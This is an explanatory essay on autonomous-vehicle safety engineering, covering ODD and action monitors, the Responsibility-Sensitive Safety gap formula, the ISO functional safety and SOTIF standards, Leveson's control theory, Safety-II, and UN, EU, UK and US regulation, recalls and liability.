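A monitor for the operational design domain (ODD) has a more clearly defined task, because people have written the limits down, but it still has to recognise them. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models that interpret images could identify 232 features of roads and weather, such as lane markings and kinds of precipitation. The best model identified 73% of them. The researchers consider this too low for a sensor that a car depends on, but good enough for checking routes in advance with human oversight. They used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now old, so current models may well do better. False alarms also matter, because a car may stop in dense traffic if its monitor wrongly indicates that it has left its ODD.

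Even a perfect ODD monitor would miss some conditions that a system's trained models have not learned to handle. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which covers camera-based aircraft landing, notes that the limits set for a whole system do not always match those of its models' training data. If a car's ODD includes rainy nights but its detector was trained without images of them, the monitor will correctly report on a rainy night that the car is within its ODD.

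Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, monitored what the car did, because the danger of a scene depends on how the car responds and not just on how unusual the scene is. Their monitor watches a video up to 2.5 seconds before the outcome, predicts what the car ought to do, and compares this with how the car then moves. It caught 77% of inappropriate actions, against 54% for a version that judged the video in one step, but it also flagged 12% of appropriate ones. The videos were computer-generated, so its performance on real roads is unknown. The approach is promising for unforeseen conditions because the monitor can draw on general knowledge instead of a list of known ones. That advantage would shrink if the car's planner relied on a similar model that made similar errors.

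### Writing safe driving as a formula

The planned path is easier to check if someone has defined what a safe path is. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, attempts to define one. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into rules that a computer can check. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must be careful where it cannot see far, and it must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

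RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident. It does not promise that the car will never be in one, which is impossible to guarantee with traffic on every side.

For two cars travelling in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *ρa*)² / (2*b*) − *v*₂² / (2*B*),

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*₁ is the speed of the rear car and *v*₂ that of the front car. The rear car takes a response time *ρ*, during which it may accelerate by up to *a*, and then brakes by at least *b*. The front car brakes by at most *B*.

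Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, and *a*, *b* and *B* are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. Then

*d* = 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3 ≈ 79 metres.

The proof that this is enough goes step by step through time. There is no collision while the gap is safe. As soon as the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car has to brake within its response time, and the formula guarantees that it will stop in time if necessary. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm the result for movement along a lane. Any doubt about RSS in this situation therefore concerns its assumptions.

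The braking limit *B* is the most important of them. If the front car hits an obstacle and stops dead, the last term disappears and the rear car needs about 135 metres. With a gap of 79 metres and braking at 4 metres per second squared, it would hit the front car at

√(31² − 2 × 4 × 63.9) ≈ 21 metres per second,

or 76 km/h. If it braked at 8 metres per second squared instead, it would stop with nearly 4 metres to spare. On a dry road the rule is thus less fragile than it looks, but the proof does not cover this margin, since it counts only on braking at 4.

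Assuming the worst would remove the problem but require a gap of 135 metres, or 4.5 seconds at this speed, and other drivers would keep moving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and want regulators to set the values. The required gap is sensitive to them. Raising the guaranteed braking *b* from 4 to 6, for example, halves the gap to 39 metres. The values may also differ on wet or icy roads, but the car then has to recognise those conditions.

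RSS helps against unforeseen planner errors. Fu and colleagues note that it can block an unsafe command without identifying what went wrong in the planner. But it calculates the gap to the vehicle ahead from the car's own perception, so it cannot check that gap if perception misses the vehicle.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on redundant sensing, and argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving could then support a limit of one death in a billion hours. The calculation holds if two subsystems make dangerous errors independently, each with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, because the probability that both do so in the same hour is then about 10⁻⁹. Cao and colleagues counted missed objects rather than hours with dangerous errors, so their results do not refute this argument. However, the results do mean that a manufacturer must demonstrate independence, which requires data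 on how often both subsystems fail together.

### Monitoring, restricting and updating

Any hazards these measures miss have to be found on the road. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises ISO's procedure as a loop. When the risk is too high, engineers improve a component, restrict a function or take another measure, then update the specification and repeat the analysis. Field monitoring after release can also trigger this loop.

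The loop depends on the problem being detected. Aslam and colleagues have their monitors save the sensor data whenever a monitor raises an alarm. This is efficient, but it saves nothing when both the detector and the monitors miss an obstacle. Complaints from passengers, police and school districts remain valuable because they do not depend on the car's software.

New software can take weeks to write and test, so the manufacturer may need to restrict its cars in the meantime. Waymo did this on roads likely to flood and on freeways. A restriction can often take effect within a day, but it may move the driving to roads with other dangers. Cars that avoid freeways, for instance, spend more time among pedestrians.

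The update brings its own risks. A new prediction method in Waymo's August 2025 release, for example, led cars to drive past stopped school buses. Retraining a detector can also create risks. In the car-park test, Aslam and colleagues added the recording of the person on the ground to the training data. The detector then recognised the person, the monitor no longer raised an alarm, and the emergency stop no longer occurred, so the ordinary driving software had to stop the car. A detector retrained this way might also mistake a rolled-up carpet for a person, causing the car to brake.

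Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that changing a single line of planning software means all testing by mileage must start again. Even if that is too strict, doubt about old test results is a good reason to keep a safety check separate from the planner. If engineers replace the planner and leave the RSS check unchanged, the check can still block some of the new planner's mistakes.

Installing an update on a few cars first also limits the damage a faulty update can do. Suppose new software causes a dangerous event once in 10,000 hours of driving, each car drives ten hours a day, and engineers need two weeks to discover and withdraw the update. A fleet of 3,000 cars would have 42 such events in that time, while a trial group of 100 cars would have one or two. The trial would have to run for about 30 days to have a 95% chance of producing at least one event. The other 2,900 cars would keep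 the old software, and if its known hazard also occurred once in 10,000 hours, they would have 87 dangerous events during the trial. A trial release is therefore much safer if an interim restriction limits the old hazard.

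## How far safety thinking has to move beyond malfunction

Safety engineers now largely accept that a car can endanger people while all its parts work, but they disagree about how much their discipline has to change. ISO has kept its original standard and added a second. Other specialists want to organise the whole subject around control, extend it to companies and regulators, or redefine safety. There is still a case for keeping failure at the centre.

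### Two standards side by side

ISO proposes the smallest change. It leaves functional safety as it was, keeping methods that work well for brakes and airbags, and uses SOTIF to cover what functional safety leaves out. An engineer who follows both standards can start from one list of vehicle-level hazards, then look for faults in the functional safety analysis and for insufficiencies and triggering conditions in the SOTIF analysis.

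Koopman and Widen describe a weakness in the older standard, ISO 26262, in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. Engineers following it tend to take hazards one at a time, reduce each risk until it is reasonable, and then call the car safe. The standard does not explicitly require them to add up the risks. If they accept 200 hazards that each cause one severe injury in a billion hours, the car as a whole causes one every 5 million hours. ISO 21448 adopts the same definitions of risk and safety. UL 4600, an American standard written for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends adding up the risks.

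Dividing the work also leaves some problems that both analyses may miss. A radar whose range shrinks with age from 100 to 70 metres has not clearly failed, and each team could reasonably expect the other to deal with it.

### Safety as control

Leveson's theory starts from a system's behaviour instead of its parts. Safety depends on keeping that behaviour within limits, which she calls safety constraints. Burton and McDermid summarise her model as a hierarchy in which each level controls the one below, so that a hazardous incident is a failure of control. For a robotaxi, the levels might be the legislature, the regulator, the company, its engineers, the driving software and the moving car. Higher levels send rules and commands down and receive reports and measurements back. STPA is the analysis method based on this theory.

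In the Tempe crash, control failed at several levels. The software did not keep the car away from the pedestrian, the operator did not correct it, and her supervisors rarely used the recordings that would have given them feedback. In Leveson's theory, a broken brake would be another way to lose control, so the study of failures remains as one part of a larger analysis.

She also holds that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. The cars that drove past stopped school buses show that it is not sufficient. A hypothetical self-parking car shows why it is not necessary. The car moves at 10 km/h, can stop within about a metre, and does so whenever its camera and lidar readings conflict. If it abandons a parking attempt ten times a day, it is very unreliable but hardly dangerous.

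Safety still requires some parts to be reliable when a system cannot reach a safe state immediately. For example, a car travelling at 108 km/h takes five seconds to stop when it decelerates at 6 metres per second squared, and its brakes and steering have to work throughout that time.

A more general objection is that if every accident counts as a loss of control, no accident could be evidence against the theory. The theory is better judged as a guide to where analysts should look. By that standard it does well on timing and interactions, though published comparisons of STPA with older methods give mixed results. Burton and McDermid add that the STPA studies of automated driving they know of cover only the car and its human operators, even though the method seems well suited to analyzing companies and regulators.

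Leveson (2020) argues in *Safety III* that none of this is new. Aerospace and defence engineers have practised a systems approach, known as System Safety, since the 1950s, and she describes her own work as an extension of it. If she is right, not all safety engineering developed around component failure, and the car industry has further to move than some others. The loss of Mars Polar Lander suggests that the tradition is not enough to prevent accidents without malfunction.

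### Resilience and failures above the level of the car

Burton and McDermid accept ISO 21448 as a significant step but think it does not go far enough. In their terms, a *robust* system can cope with events its designers foresaw, while a *resilient* one can also cope with unforeseen ones. The standard calls for manufacturers to argue that unknown triggering conditions are rare enough, whereas Burton and McDermid want the car to remain safe when it meets one.

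For example, a rule to slow down in fog makes a car more robust. A rule to slow down whenever other road users repeatedly act in ways the software did not predict could make the car more resilient, because the rule might help during a street festival, a police chase or an event nobody has thought of.

Researchers have proposed the self-adaptive system as a general design for this. One program drives, and another estimates the current risk and changes the first program's behaviour when the risk gets too high. Burton and McDermid point out that this is difficult because the supervising program has to detect dangers that the driving program misses. The people who write the supervising program face the same gap between what they intend and what they can specify.

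Burton and McDermid's idea of a systemic failure, in which parts and surroundings interact to make the whole system fail, extends to organisations. A regulator can contribute to such a failure by allowing cars onto the road too early or by not intervening when accidents rise. They therefore want regulators to consider "systematic task complexity", meaning how hard it is to model everything that matters for a task. Recognising speed-limit signs to warn a driver is simpler in this sense than recognising pedestrians for automated driving in a city. They expect any measure of complexity to be relative and leave the criteria to future research.

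They also want companies to define risk indicators when the cars go into service and report some of them to the authorities. They describe a proposal by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, for a regulator that would monitor the cars in use. The regulator would work with any manufacturer whose cars exceeded a target. If every make had the same problem, it would conclude that the technical rules were at fault and update them.

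These proposals would have helped in Tempe, where oversight by both the company and the state was weak. Resilience is harder to assess, because nobody can write a test for an event that nobody has foreseen. An assessor could approximate such a test by keeping some scenarios secret until the day, so that at least the developers have not foreseen them.

Monitoring can also make a company too cautious without anyone noticing. Burton and McDermid doubt that monitoring would reveal when a manufacturer had left out a safe and useful behaviour because it could not prove the behaviour safe.

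### New definitions for cars without drivers

Koopman and Widen argue that taking away the driver means losing someone who did four jobs engineers rarely had to specify. Drivers dealt with the unexpected, kept the car out of conditions it could not handle, adjusted to what other people were doing, and obeyed the law.

San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, many of which were not crashes. In some, a car may have stopped because it could not find a safe way to continue, and then blocked a fire engine. No one could definitively show that any incident in the city had injured a person. ISO's definition of harm covers only injury and damage to health, so engineers could easily overlook a stop that blocks a fire engine, or even count it as a successful safety measure.

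Koopman and Widen therefore propose new definitions, which in simplified form are:

- A **loss** is any adverse outcome, including damage to property or the environment and negative effects on society.
- **Risk** combines the probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, with its importance to the people affected.
- A **safety constraint** is a limit that those people's requirements place on risk or on other aspects of the system.
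- A system is **acceptable** if a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, shows that it meets all its safety constraints.

Judging safety by constraints instead of total harm changes the calculation as well as the vocabulary. Cars that halved total deaths but doubled pedestrian deaths would pass a test that required only a lower total, but they would fail a constraint that pedestrian deaths must not rise. A reduction in other deaths cannot make up for breaking that constraint.

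Constraints can also spare engineers an analysis they could hardly carry out. Instead of modelling a whole city's emergency services, they could require a car to leave the traffic lanes when a fire engine is nearby with its lights and siren on, even if the software estimates no risk of collision. Another rule could keep cars away from a street where a robotaxi is already stuck.

The definitions leave open who sets the constraints and what happens when they conflict. A fire chief might want stopped cars out of the traffic lanes, while cyclists want them out of the cycle lane. Koopman and Widen also count it as a safety problem that robotaxis may draw passengers away from public transport, which is safer than driving. That could matter a great deal to a city, but an engineer can't address it by working on a path planner.

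Koopman and Widen want to change the present terms rather than interpret them more generously. They argue that a standard has to be explicit because companies have a strong incentive to read it in whatever way makes compliance cheapest. This argument is persuasive for the obstruction of fire engines, which a company can measure and reduce. They accept that ISO 26262 could keep narrower definitions for its own purpose, and they present their proposal as the start of a discussion.

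### Learning from what goes right

The psychologist Erik Hollnagel thinks safety specialists pay too much attention to accidents. In a 2014 book he contrasts Safety-I, the effort to make as few things as possible go wrong, with Safety-II, the effort to make as many things as possible go right. Safety-II specialists study ordinary work and the small adjustments people make to keep it going.

The school-bus problem suggests how recording more than violations might help. Suppose that a fleet meets 3,000 stopped buses a week and that three cars drive on illegally. An engineer who investigates only violations has three cases to study. If the software also recorded how close each car came to driving on, a software release that brought all of them slightly closer to doing so would show up in 3,000 measurements within a week.

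Leveson replies in *Safety III* that Hollnagel's Safety-I is a straw man, because in 40 years of work across many industries she has not come across one that approaches safety as he describes. For example, Hollnagel writes that accident analysis and risk assessment imply a belief that designers can foresee everything that might go wrong. Leveson answers that she has never met an engineer who believed this, and that engineers commonly speak of "unknown unknowns". Hollnagel also writes that safety competes with productivity because Safety-I focuses on preventing bad outcomes. Leveson says this does not follow, and that the most effective preventive measures increase productivity.

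Her main objection to Safety-II itself is that it relies almost entirely on the behaviour of human operators. She argues that resilience has to be built into the whole system, and that industries that relied on operators in the past had many accidents and usually blamed the operators. She also notes that after 200 pages of criticism, Hollnagel recommends keeping the existing practices and adding Safety-II to them.

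That last point removes much of the conflict, since a company can both investigate its violations and study its ordinary stops. The charge that Hollnagel attacks a straw man is only partly fair. Koopman and Widen find an implicit assumption in ISO 26262 that a system will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent. That is close to the view Hollnagel describes, even if no individual engineer holds it. Safety and productivity also do not always go together. Waymo, for example, gave up freeway trips because of the construction zones.

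Safety-II doesn't fit driverless cars well, because no operator is on board to make the adjustments. Remote staff, police officers and other drivers still make some of these adjustments, and their successes are worth studying. But as Leveson says, the car's own ability to adapt has to come from its designers.

### The case for keeping failure at the centre

One defence of the older view relies on how terms are defined. ISO 26262 describes malfunctioning behaviour as a failure *or unintended behaviour* with respect to the design intent. No designer intended a car to brake hard for a road sign, so one could say the car malfunctioned. Combined with the broad definition of a fault that some computer scientists use, this reading would bring nearly every case under a single standard.

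Treating a classifier's misreading of a sign as a malfunction is hard to reconcile with the scope of ISO 26262, which leaves out how well a function performs when nothing has failed. It would also achieve little, because duplicate channels and careful code checks would not stop the classifier from misreading signs.

A stronger defence is that parts still break, and that failures matter more without a driver. Suppose a malfunction could kill someone (S3) in a very common situation (E4), but a driver could easily control it (C1). The three class numbers add up to 8, which gives level B. If nobody is at the wheel and no one else can prevent the harm, controllability becomes C3, and the total rises to 10, which gives level D. Automation therefore increases the amount of functional safety work.

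Faults caused far fewer of the Californian disengagements than functional insufficiencies did, probably partly because engineers have worked for decades to prevent them. A manufacturer that neglected this work would soon see more faults. The failure view is right about how much of the work has to continue, but it gives engineers no reason to look for situations the design doesn't cover when every part has passed its tests.

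### The same school bus under each approach

Waymo's school-bus problem shows how the approaches would change an engineer's work in practice. The table lists what each would add or emphasise.

| Approach | What the engineer would do |
|---|---|
| ISO's two standards | Test each new release with stopped school buses, and separately check for faults in sensors, computers and brakes |
| Leveson: control | Forbid the car to move while a stop arm is out, then check every program and person able to make it move |
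| Burton and McDermid: systemic failure | Also check how the company reviews old features after an update, and agree with the regulator on a violation rate that requires action |
| Koopman and Widen: redefinition | Count every illegal pass as a violated constraint, even with no child nearby and a good overall crash record |
| Hollnagel: Safety-II | Study the thousands of correct stops for signs that the cars are becoming less patient |
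| Failure view | Treat the behaviour as a systematic fault, trace it to a requirement, correct it and retest |

Leveson's approach seems the most likely to have prevented the problem before the August 2025 release. The engineers would not have needed to foresee how the new prediction method would interact with the old feature, because the constraint applies regardless of why the car moves. Writing the constraint would not have taken much imagination either, since American traffic law already contains the rule. The same check would have covered the case in Austin where a remote agent's wrong answer sent a car past a bus.

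The constraint would work only if the car detected the stop arm, so the engineers would still need ISO 21448 to deal with the limits of perception. Enough tests of each release with stopped buses might also have revealed the problem. Most of the other measures would have shortened the time between the first violation and the correction.

### What regulators have adopted

Regulators have largely followed ISO in treating the two kinds of hazard side by side. UN Regulation 157 requires assessors to be competent in ISO 21448, and German rules accept compliance with the standard as the state of the art. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, makes the division explicit. It requires manufacturers to address both functional safety, which it defines in terms of malfunctioning behaviour, and "operational safety", which concerns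 hazards "without system faults" from functional insufficiencies, conditions such as fog, and foreseeable misuse.

The main rules stood as follows in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Awaiting the end of an objection period | Safety case, safety management system, monitoring in use |
| UN global technical regulation | Approved in June 2026, but each country decides how to apply it | Largely the same |
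| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, with limits on numbers | Functional and operational safety |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Partly in effect | Safety principles, still in draft |
| US federal law | Recalls apply, but no safety rule specific to automated driving was in force in May 2026 | Remedy of safety defects |

The UN's vehicle standards forum approved its rules on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US support them, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules are split into two texts because there are two treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN regulation binds the countries that apply it, which recognise each other's approvals, while the global technical regulation is a template for other countries,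 including the US and China.

Draft Regulation No. 185, the binding text, is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the treaty object.

Both texts require a safety case, as UL 4600 does. For the car that brakes for road signs, the manufacturer might claim that needless braking happens less than once in 100,000 hours. Its evidence could include 300,000 hours of test driving without needless braking, and it would have to argue that those hours resemble later use. UL 4600 also requires the company to track indicators after release. If needless braking is more frequent in customers' cars than the claim allows, the company has to find out why and revise the safety case.

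According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the safety management system and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits public roads, because a fixed test covers only the scenarios someone has listed. But it makes the result depend on the assessor's skill and strictness. Since countries recognise each other's approvals, a manufacturer could be tempted to apply to the most lenient authority.

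Inside Global Tech describes the level of safety the UN standard requires as at least that of a competent and careful human driver. This is stricter than a comparison with all human drivers, some of whom are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo's published crash rates use the broader comparison, so they would not be enough to prove that its cars meet the standard.

The EU's definition of unreasonable risk is closer to an average. It compares the overall risk to occupants and other road users with that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. On its own, this definition would allow the hypothetical cars that halve deaths but kill more pedestrians. But the regulation also contains the kind of constraints Koopman and Widen want. The car must obey traffic rules, must not weigh people's lives by their personal characteristics, and must not put its occupants'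 lives above those of people outside.

Such detailed requirements can still have gaps. After an accident, an EU-approved car must aim to stop and carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends in "the safest possible place" given the traffic and the road. The Cruise car in San Francisco was also moving to a safer place when it dragged a pedestrian. The EU regulation includes a general requirement to protect human life, but its rule for accidents does not specifically require the car to check for someone underneath before moving again.

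The EU has also limited numbers, allowing manufacturers to register up to 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type per year since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets the technical requirements for lifting this limit, starting with automated valet parking. Vehicles using this system may travel at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in their path. Starting with a slow task in a restricted place is close to Burton and McDermid's recommendation that regulators consider the complexity of the task.

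Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, but CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* expects full implementation only in the second half of 2027. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* reports that the first significant parts, which provide a basis for taxi and bus services, have taken effect. The government published draft safety principles for consultation in *Automated vehicles* (2026) and will use the final version to decide which vehicles to authorise. According to ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the principles include obeying traffic rules, responding to hazards, staying within defined limits and protecting vulnerable road users. All of these describe how the car should behave, whatever the cause of a lapse.

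### Defects in cars that work

American recall law covers hazards without malfunction under its existing definition of a defect. The federal statute includes defects in a vehicle's *performance* as well as in its construction, components or materials. NHTSA can therefore act when a car behaves dangerously, without first finding a broken part.

A recall of Tesla's driver-assistance software is perhaps the clearest example of a hazard without a malfunction. As Koopman and Widen recount, the software was programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h), which is illegal. It followed its specification exactly, and NHTSA still treated the behaviour as a safety defect. In another case, a driver-assistance system was involved in at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles, which injured 15 people and killed one. The eventual recall was based on a pattern of crashes in which the system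 had let drivers use it in unsuitable conditions without paying enough attention, rather than on a specific fault that engineers could reproduce.

The legal consequences are the same as for a faulty brake. NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025), a letter to Waymo about the collisions with chains and gates, states that the company may not sell vehicles with a reported defect until it has remedied them. Waymo had already updated every affected car by 26 December 2024, more than four months before it filed the recall.

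This approach avoids arguments about whether a cause was a fault or an insufficiency, but it usually works only after something has gone wrong. Under the European system, a manufacturer has to convince an authority before selling the car. The US could move in that direction by adopting parts of the UN's global technical regulation. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked the public in January about the draft regulation's feasibility, its effect on innovation and possible conflicts with American standards.

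### Responsibility and liability

A recall corrects the cars but does not settle who should answer for an injury. *Mind the gaps* (Burton, McDermid and colleagues, 2020) describes two problems that can follow from the semantic gap between what people intend and what they specify. The normal conditions for holding someone morally responsible for harm may be missing, which is a *responsibility gap*, or the normal conditions for compensating a victim may be, which is a *liability gap*.

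People usually hold someone responsible for an outcome if that person had some control over it and could have foreseen it. Suppose a driverless car had hit a child while passing a school bus because of the interaction in Waymo's software. The engineers who wrote the old feature for priority vehicles could not have known about a prediction method that did not yet exist. Those who wrote the new method may have had no control over how other programs used its predictions. The managers who approved the release had more control, but perhaps no warning. It is easier to hold the company responsible than any one of these people, because the company controlled the whole process and could have tested the result.

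At level 2, blame may instead fall too heavily on one person. Koopman and Widen use the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs the blame and shields the system from it. The driver in the San Antonio crash neglected his duty to watch the road, but Ford had chosen an attention test that he could pass while looking away almost all the time.

Liability can be harder to prove when nothing has broken. Instead of pointing to a burst brake line, the victim's lawyer may have to show that the specification was inadequate or the training data too narrow, which takes experts and access to the company's records. The company can answer that it followed ISO 21448 and met its targets for residual risk.

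A clear rule of behaviour makes a negligence claim easier. Koopman and Widen point out that if a car ignores a stop sign and hits a pedestrian it has not detected, the company could face a claim for negligent driving, and the victim would not need to prove that the detector should have been better. This is another reason to write safety requirements as limits on what the car may do.

Recorded data also help, and both the UN and EU rules require cars to store them. For each recorded event, the EU requires the time, position, reason and software version, among other details. The listed events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres, failures and exchanges with remote staff. An investigator could therefore see that a car had sent a remote operator a query about a school bus. But a car that drove past the bus without an emergency manoeuvre or contacting an operator would not have to record the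 event. The required data also don't include how the software classified the objects around the car, which the NTSB needed to know to explain the crash in Tempe.
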